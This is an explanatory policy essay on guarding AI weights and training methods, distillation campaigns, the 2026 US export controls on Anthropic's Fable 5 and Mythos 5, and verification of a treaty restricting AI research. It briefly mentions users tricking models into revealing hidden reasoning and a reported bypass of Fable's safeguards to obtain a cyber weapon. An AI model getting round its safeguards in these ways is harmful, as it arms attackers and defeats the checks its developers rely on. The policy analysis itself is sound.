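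Weights are easier to guard than algorithms because they are large and can stay on a few servers. An ordinary gigabit connection could carry the 500-gigabyte model from the earlier example in a little over an hour. If the company capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, the theft would take nearly six days, giving its security staff time to notice. The cap wouldn't protect algorithms in the same way, because an employee can remember the ideas behind them.

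A thief who steals model weights can run the model at once, but learns little about the data and training that produced it. Stolen methods take longer to use, since the thief needs a cluster and some months to train a model, but they allow the thief to keep improving it. In a software-led acceleration, stolen weights would soon be out of date, unless the model was good enough at research to help the thief find new methods.

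### Security, staff and publication

A widely used scale from the research organisation RAND has five security levels. The lowest should stop amateurs, the third should stop cybercrime groups and malicious insiders, and the fifth should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. The report found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although a successful theft by a state might never become public.

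Defending against states is much harder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protection from top-tier attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security and warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage. It proposes hardware that would protect the weights even if attackers got into the surrounding computers. Such hardware would not protect a training method that hundreds of employees discuss every day. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the security of algorithmic secrets is likely more neglected than the security of weights.

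Companies can vet staff and tell each team only what it needs to know, but researchers work faster when they know what their colleagues have tried. Staff also change jobs, and California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids departing employees to take confidential information with them, but a company can hardly prove that a former researcher is using what they remember about a failed experiment.

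Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, few enough for governments to consider special rules. If AI systems take over the research, fewer people may need to know each secret, but the systems would need access to it, and they are easy to copy. However, Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring employees.

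Leading companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons, so a government limit on publication would mostly affect universities and companies that choose to publish. Reviewers could check papers on sensitive topics before publication. In the United States, a ban on publishing privately funded research would face a serious free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, and Congress would probably have to authorize an agency to impose it.

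Limits on releasing weights would be easier to define, since a company either posts the file or doesn't. They would have to take effect before release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But an American limit wouldn't bind the Chinese developers who publish strong models only months behind the frontier.

### Distillation

Through distillation, a rival can obtain some of a model's abilities from its answers, without stealing anything from the company's servers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use the strong model:

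- It writes new training examples.
- It reveals its reasoning step by step, and the weaker model learns to imitate it. American developers often hide this reasoning, but users can sometimes trick a model into showing it.
- It removes errors and duplicates from existing data.
- It grades the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

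CNAS compares the total with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1. An equal split of the exchanges would have given each of the three companies about 8 to 21 times as much, but DeepSeek had only 150,000 of them, against 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). If all exchanges were about equally long, DeepSeek's came to between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than its own dataset. DeepSeek still makes some of China's best models, so distillation from Claude can't be the main reason for its success.

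MiniMax and Moonshot may have gained more, but outsiders can't tell how much. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the gain properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't have made the effort without a benefit. It is reasonable to infer from this that distillation helps, but not how many months it saves.

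American developers can look for accounts that send similar requests in huge numbers. But each company sees only its own traffic, and when customers use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic may see little or none of that traffic. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that fear of antitrust law has discouraged companies from defending themselves together.

Sokhansanj, like CNAS, wants companies and the government to share more information, but rejects the idea that distillation is theft. Copyright doesn't protect text that an AI wrote without enough human authorship. Trade-secret law protects information that a company tries to keep secret, and any customer can get ordinary answers. The best legal route is probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which could apply when someone a company has cut off returns under a false identity. A new property right in model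 outputs would burden legitimate developers, who distil their own models and one another's. At a trial this year, Elon Musk acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

In April 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would publicly list the organisations responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Sanctions could discourage further campaigns, but they can't remove what a model has already learned.

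### From exporting weights to using a model

American export law first covered the weights of advanced general-purpose models in January 2025. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the main exemptions covered open-weight models, closed models less powerful than the best open ones, and exports to most destinations by companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

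The rule's threshold, like other compute thresholds, would have missed a capable model trained efficiently enough to stay below 10^26. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect.

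A month after that decision, the Commerce Department used export law much more drastically. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could use its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the reversal to added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration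 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

The government and Anthropic also disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser. He said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that revealed a few minor software flaws, all of which were already known and could be found with other public models. The government published no evidence that would let outsiders decide between these accounts.

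The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if a product might otherwise reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had often sent similar private letters to chip exporters. None had been nearly as broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

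Lawyers mainly dispute whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. The customer sends prompts and receives answers, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown points to official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export law. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the Commerce Department lacked the power to regulate it.

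Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to argue that access to a model is equivalent to a transfer of it, because users can distil the model by training another on its outputs. The essay objects that the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is good legally but weaker in practice, because companies already distil models using millions of exchanges.

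Rozenshtein thinks the weights are the best fit for export law, since they are the actual technology. Controlling them wouldn't affect ordinary customers, but it could bar foreign researchers at American companies from their own work, including some who might be needed to fix a safety problem. Rozenshtein also considers a theory under which dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, count as controlled technology. The Harvard essay replies that the letter covered the models as a whole and named no such answers.

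No court has resolved the dispute. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate (S&P Global, 2026). In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also described export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

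The June letter took effect within hours, far faster than any restriction on chips. But Anthropic's American staff could still use both models, so the letter was poorly suited to slowing research inside the company. The letter also gave foreign customers a reason to consider other suppliers. The next day, according to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised it as available without borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the letter, so the letter probably influenced the advertising more than the release.

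### Older attempts to control knowledge

Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the United States has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private person works it out independently. The law supported strong secrecy inside government laboratories, but spies had already given much of the original bomb design to the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949. In 1979, the government won a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

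A physical bottleneck also reinforced nuclear secrecy. A country that knows how to build a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, conspicuous plants to make. Chips are the equivalent bottleneck for AI, but better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs. A rule that made efficient training methods secret from the moment they were created would therefore be backed by a weaker physical bottleneck. It would also cover researchers at universities and private companies, most of whom have never held a security clearance.

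Secrecy orders for inventions are narrower. Under a 1951 law, the US patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention that would harm national security. An order normally lasts a year, but the office can renew it, and the inventor can ask for compensation. In 1978, officials imposed an order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and lifted it within months after protests. These orders are a useful model for AI policy because they combine case-by-case review with payment for losses. But the government usually learns of an invention from a patent application, and an AI company that wants to keep a training method secret has no reason to file one.

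The closest precedent for software comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries, not including China, coordinate their export controls. In 2013 they agreed to control tools for making and operating "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defences. When the United States proposed its version in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need licences to share newly found flaws with colleagues abroad. The countries added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in 2022.

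The same difficulty arose in June 2026, when cybersecurity executives asked the government to restore access to Anthropic's models, arguing that the order restricting it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds software flaws, so a control on the whole model affects both. Cremean argues in *AI Export Controls* (2025) that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that any new ones should be narrow. The law requires officials to consider whether foreigners already have the technology, how a control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread.

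### What secrecy costs

A method that stays hidden from Chinese companies usually stays hidden from American competitors, universities and the public too. In a software-led acceleration, the company with the best methods can use them to find the next ones, so its advantage can grow without buying more chips. Outsiders also have less evidence of how fast the company is progressing, as with the figures Anthropic removed from METR's report. Secrecy hinders independent safety researchers as well, because many experiments on a model's internal workings require its weights, and a safeguard designed for last year's methods may fail with new ones.

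Sokhansanj argues for openness partly on grounds of fairness. AI companies built their models on published research, open-source software and the writing of millions of people, so they have a weak claim to stop others from learning from the results. Open models and lawful distillation also help keep a few companies from controlling AI. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, and secrecy may delay others by only a few months.

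Supporters of secrecy can reply that openness is irreversible. Someone who obtains the weights can remove the safeguards and pass the model on, and no later law will recover every copy. A few months of secrecy may also be enough to fix the software flaws that a new model can exploit, if companies and governments use the time for that. This reply is most convincing for the weights of a model with a new and dangerous ability, and much less convincing for a method that several companies are likely to discover soon anyway.

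A government could ask companies to protect their best weights and most valuable training methods while publishing safety tests, incident reports and the pace of their progress. Publishing how much the required compute fell last year wouldn't reveal the method, but rivals could learn from it that a large gain is possible, which is sometimes the most useful part of a secret. Companies could report the most sensitive figures confidentially, but then the public would have to trust the regulator.

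## Could countries verify limits on AI research itself?

Even perfect secrecy wouldn't stop a company from finding better methods and using them itself. Better methods would also weaken an international cap on training compute, just as they weaken the legal thresholds discussed earlier. Some authors conclude that a lasting cap would also require limits on research.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI far smarter than people could cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Readers who think the danger is smaller will judge the trade-offs differently, but milder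 agreements, such as a shared limit on the pace of AI development, would raise many of the same verification problems.

### Why a cap on compute isn't enough

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. By the drafters' calculation, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A hidden cluster of up to 16 H100s is therefore of little use for banned training initially.

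Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^24 FLOP to develop when the treaty starts. Once better methods have cut that a hundredfold, 16 hidden chips can develop it in a week. Countries could respond by lowering the limit on cluster size, but they would soon be unable to lower it further.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time for a hundredfold fall | Cluster limit needed after two years to keep the original protection |
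|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 2 H100s |
| 10× | 2 years | A sixth of one H100 |
| 60× | 1.1 years | Less than a hundredth of one H100 |

These times may be too short, because some methods help small runs less than large ones. But Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required compute 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the historical rate. Unlike a steady decline, a jump might leave governments no time to adjust, and a different approach to AI that needed far fewer chips would be even worse.

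A ban on research could help a great deal even if some people evaded it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher, one of the drafters, guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold reduction in required compute that now takes a year would take between 10 and 100 years. Scher calls the guess speculative. The slowdown would also depend on who continued, since researchers in a well-funded state project would make more progress than the same number of isolated academics.

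### The two pillars of the draft

The first pillar is chip controls: governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how they are used. The second pillar restricts research. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern both pillars, and a technical body would run the inspections. Both countries have to take part because, by the proposal's estimate, an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact that bound only those two countries might last a couple of years.

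The technical body would sort restricted research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that must stop. The draft covers four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its capabilities or cut the compute it needs
- methods for training across scattered sites or otherwise evading the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would be easier to hide

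Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. Countries may not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited work. If a country cheats, the others can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its AI projects or attack its data centres.

### Who might cheat, and how to find them

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state may run a secret project with good security and hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek is easy to find and mostly law-abiding, but very good at AI. A rogue academic or small group has few resources and would progress slowly unless it found a new approach. Inspectors have to discover that a secret project exists, whereas with a known company they only have to work out what its staff are doing.

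Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and sorts each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

| Aim | Mechanisms | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Monitor declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
| Check declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Chips that run only approved models |
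| Stop tools and knowledge from spreading | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Protecting algorithms and data |

For covert projects, Scher puts most trust in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. For known companies, Scher favours the automated reviews of code and model outputs described earlier. Governments could start some simpler measures now, such as interviews or statements signed by several employees that no banned work is under way.

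### Four checks and their precedents

A whistleblower can reveal a project that leaves no trace outside its building. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That program works because the penalties on guilty companies fund the rewards. A government that hides a laboratory won't pay a fine to a foreign inspectorate, so treaty members would have to fund the rewards themselves. Whistleblowers would also risk prison or worse, so the draft offers asylum to them and their families and cancels any confidentiality contract that would silence them. The draft acknowledges that cash rewards may look like paying people to betray their country.

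Informants are most likely to expose large projects. If each member independently has a 1% chance of reporting, a project of 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure (1 − 0.99^200), compared with 10% for a project of 10.

Resident auditors would work full-time inside selected companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have done at nuclear plants since 1978. Those inspectors compare a plant's daily operations with known procedures. An AI auditor would also have to recognise when an unfamiliar idea was forbidden, which would require nearly as much expertise as the researchers have.

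The draft would also place American and Chinese auditors in each other's companies, whereas the nuclear inspectors work only in their own country. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did let each side watch the gates of certain former missile factories for up to thirteen years. Inspectors could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them, but they couldn't enter the site. A Chinese auditor inside Anthropic would see far more, including methods that would be valuable if either country later left the agreement.

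Reviewing training code, as explained earlier, can catch people who need a monitored cluster to exploit a new method, even if nobody saw them invent it. Under the draft it could work like this:

1. A developer that wants to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP submits its code.
2. Software compares the methods in the code with an approved list and reports any it doesn't recognise.
3. Inspectors decide whether an unfamiliar method matters for frontier AI, and refuse the run if it does.
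4. They then confirm that the chips ran the code they approved.

The closest arms-control precedent is probably the START I treaty, under which Washington and Moscow gave each other almost all the flight data from their missile tests. But sharing training code would reveal more than sharing flight data did, because code is closer to a blueprint than to a record of performance. Automated review would help limit how much code each side had to show the other, if both sides trusted the review software.

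Code review has a more serious gap, because a developer can run approved code on much better training data. Scher suggests limiting the share of AI-written text in the data, or the subjects it covers, but these rules would be hard to define and check. If better data accounts for most recent progress, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho believes, code review alone would miss the main source of gains.

Challenge inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. The draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site, and inspectors may check people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, carried out by a team that both sides accept.

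However, the draft requires the Executive Council to approve every inspection by consensus. With only the United States and China on the council, either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes within 12 hours to stop it.

Even so, no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one after the 2018 attack in Douma instead of launching airstrikes. If governments wouldn't use the procedure in such a prominent case, including it in an AI treaty wouldn't guarantee that they would use it there.

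Evidence of AI research is also easier to remove than chips. A 24-hour deadline for challenge inspections is short enough to stop a country from secretly moving thousands of chips, but staff could send a model's weights elsewhere within hours and delete their code in seconds. These inspections are therefore better suited to finding hidden chips than to proving what people did with them.

### When the researchers are machines

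As long as people do the research, inspectors could conceivably interview everyone important to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. If each interview took one inspector a day, about 25 inspectors could interview all 5,000 every year, and about 350 could interview the 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, which is too many to interview.

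From 1994, governments used the International Science and Technology Center to find peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. Governments would have good reason to do the same for AI researchers if a treaty put thousands of them out of work.

AI systems that can do research remove the need for most of these people. Scher argues that illicit projects now need both experts and chips, but would eventually need only chips and a capable model. By the estimates given earlier, eight H100s could run 80 copies of a capable model, and eight were enough to develop about half of the methods in Barnett's catalogue. A hidden cluster of 16, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, could do both at once. The 80 copies could run very few experiments, so they might progress slowly. But nobody could interview them, and only a handful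 of people would run the cluster, so there would be few potential whistleblowers.

The draft also lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 it wasn't clear that these could contribute much to frontier research. That assumption looks much weaker after Anthropic reported a year later that AI led 26% of its research and development work. Countries signing a treaty now would have to monitor what existing models do as well as prevent the training of new ones.

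Scher suggests keeping future models weak at research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data and testing them before approval. Such models would probably be less useful to programmers, and tests can't yet establish the most a model could do with better tools or further training. The rule also wouldn't limit models that already exist.

### Losing the option to stop

Governments might want such a treaty later even if they don't want one today. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes fifteen developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible by then and rates how reversible each one is.

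| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to fool chip monitoring |
| Thresholds | Better algorithms; new approaches and heavier use of inference | Training across scattered sites; failed research limits | – |
| Dangerous models | Creating one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people | – | – |
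| Politics | – | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The five developments that Barnett considers almost irreversible involve ideas or models, which people can copy. Researchers would still know a better algorithm after a treaty banned it. A country that had deleted every copy of a model couldn't prove this to its rivals, because the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and developers save many versions during training.

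A government that hid a stock of chips could still change its mind and open the building to inspectors. It could also reverse a refusal of inspections, though Barnett warns that military data centres will be especially contentious. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

There is no clear point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do. There is also no reliable test of whether a model could start a dangerous chain of automated research. Barnett concludes that governments should act early.

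This argument would have supported acting at any time in the past few years, and it doesn't show how much a government should sacrifice now. It works best for measures that require little sacrifice and are useful anyway. Barnett's recommendations are mostly of this kind. They include tracking chips, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and exchanging information with China. None of them halts research, although Barnett thinks holding back AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

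### The case against restricting research

Nobody can reliably define dangerous research in advance. The draft restricts work that would "significantly increase" general capabilities but encourages work on particular applications. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, they presented it mainly as a better way to translate languages. An official applying the draft might well have allowed that work. To be sure of catching such research, officials would have to restrict much of machine learning. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body revise the categories as it learned more, which would help, but researchers couldn't be sure that a legal project would stay legal.

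Free speech is a further obstacle in the United States, as it is for the limits on publication discussed earlier. Even for nuclear secrets, the courts never settled whether the government may restrict what private people discover, and AI research involves far more people. The drafters point out that scientists sometimes accept limits themselves. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous recombinant DNA experiments. But they were restricting certain experiments in their own field, while the draft would end the main work of several very large companies.

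Enforcement would also require a lot of surveillance. Officials would follow researchers' careers, question them and perhaps install monitoring software on their work computers. Scher warns that governments could turn such powers to political repression. The drafters answer that an unrestricted race is the greater danger to liberty, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Even if they are right, officials in a country without independent courts could abuse a register of monitored researchers, whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence.

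A long halt would also sacrifice benefits. People could still use existing models and build specialised ones, but general-purpose models have begun to contribute to science. At the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described a molecular machine that might lead to new gene therapies, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In the same speech he warned of AI-assisted biological weapons and loss of control. The drafters think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify giving up such discoveries. That conclusion depends heavily on the 10% figure and on whether a halt would reduce the risk.

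### What governments have agreed so far

The drafters acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty didn't exist. Since then, politicians and companies have called for more oversight, but the major powers have not accepted limits on research.

On 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and executives published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", as Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports. They wanted Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but according to Fortune (2026) they didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

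Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission went further on 21 September. In the joint statement published as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they asked for three things:

- Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
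- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

An institution of this kind could one day verify limits on research, but the statement doesn't propose such limits. Neither the United States nor China signed it, although their companies do most of the research that the limits would cover.

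The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed the statement but wanted more. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. It also called for investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between Washington and Beijing, and opposed any liability protection for AI companies. The statement doesn't define the limit on recursive self-improvement. Hardware alone couldn't enforce one, since a chip's activity rarely reveals whether it is doing AI research. Inspectors inside the companies would be more useful. Brakel notes that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems.

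Two days after the leaders' statement, the Security Council discussed AI. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Russia's representative wanted each country to set its own controls, and China's called for cooperation that gave development and safety equal weight. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, alongside systems for evaluating frontier models. A ban on one use of AI would be much easier to define than a ban on a field of research.

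The Paris Declaration of 9 November includes a few things verification would need. In the text published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Nine governments and nine companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but the United States and China again did not. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

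The United States and China have at least agreed to talk. In late September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The draft treaty would require both governments to let each other's inspectors into their AI companies.
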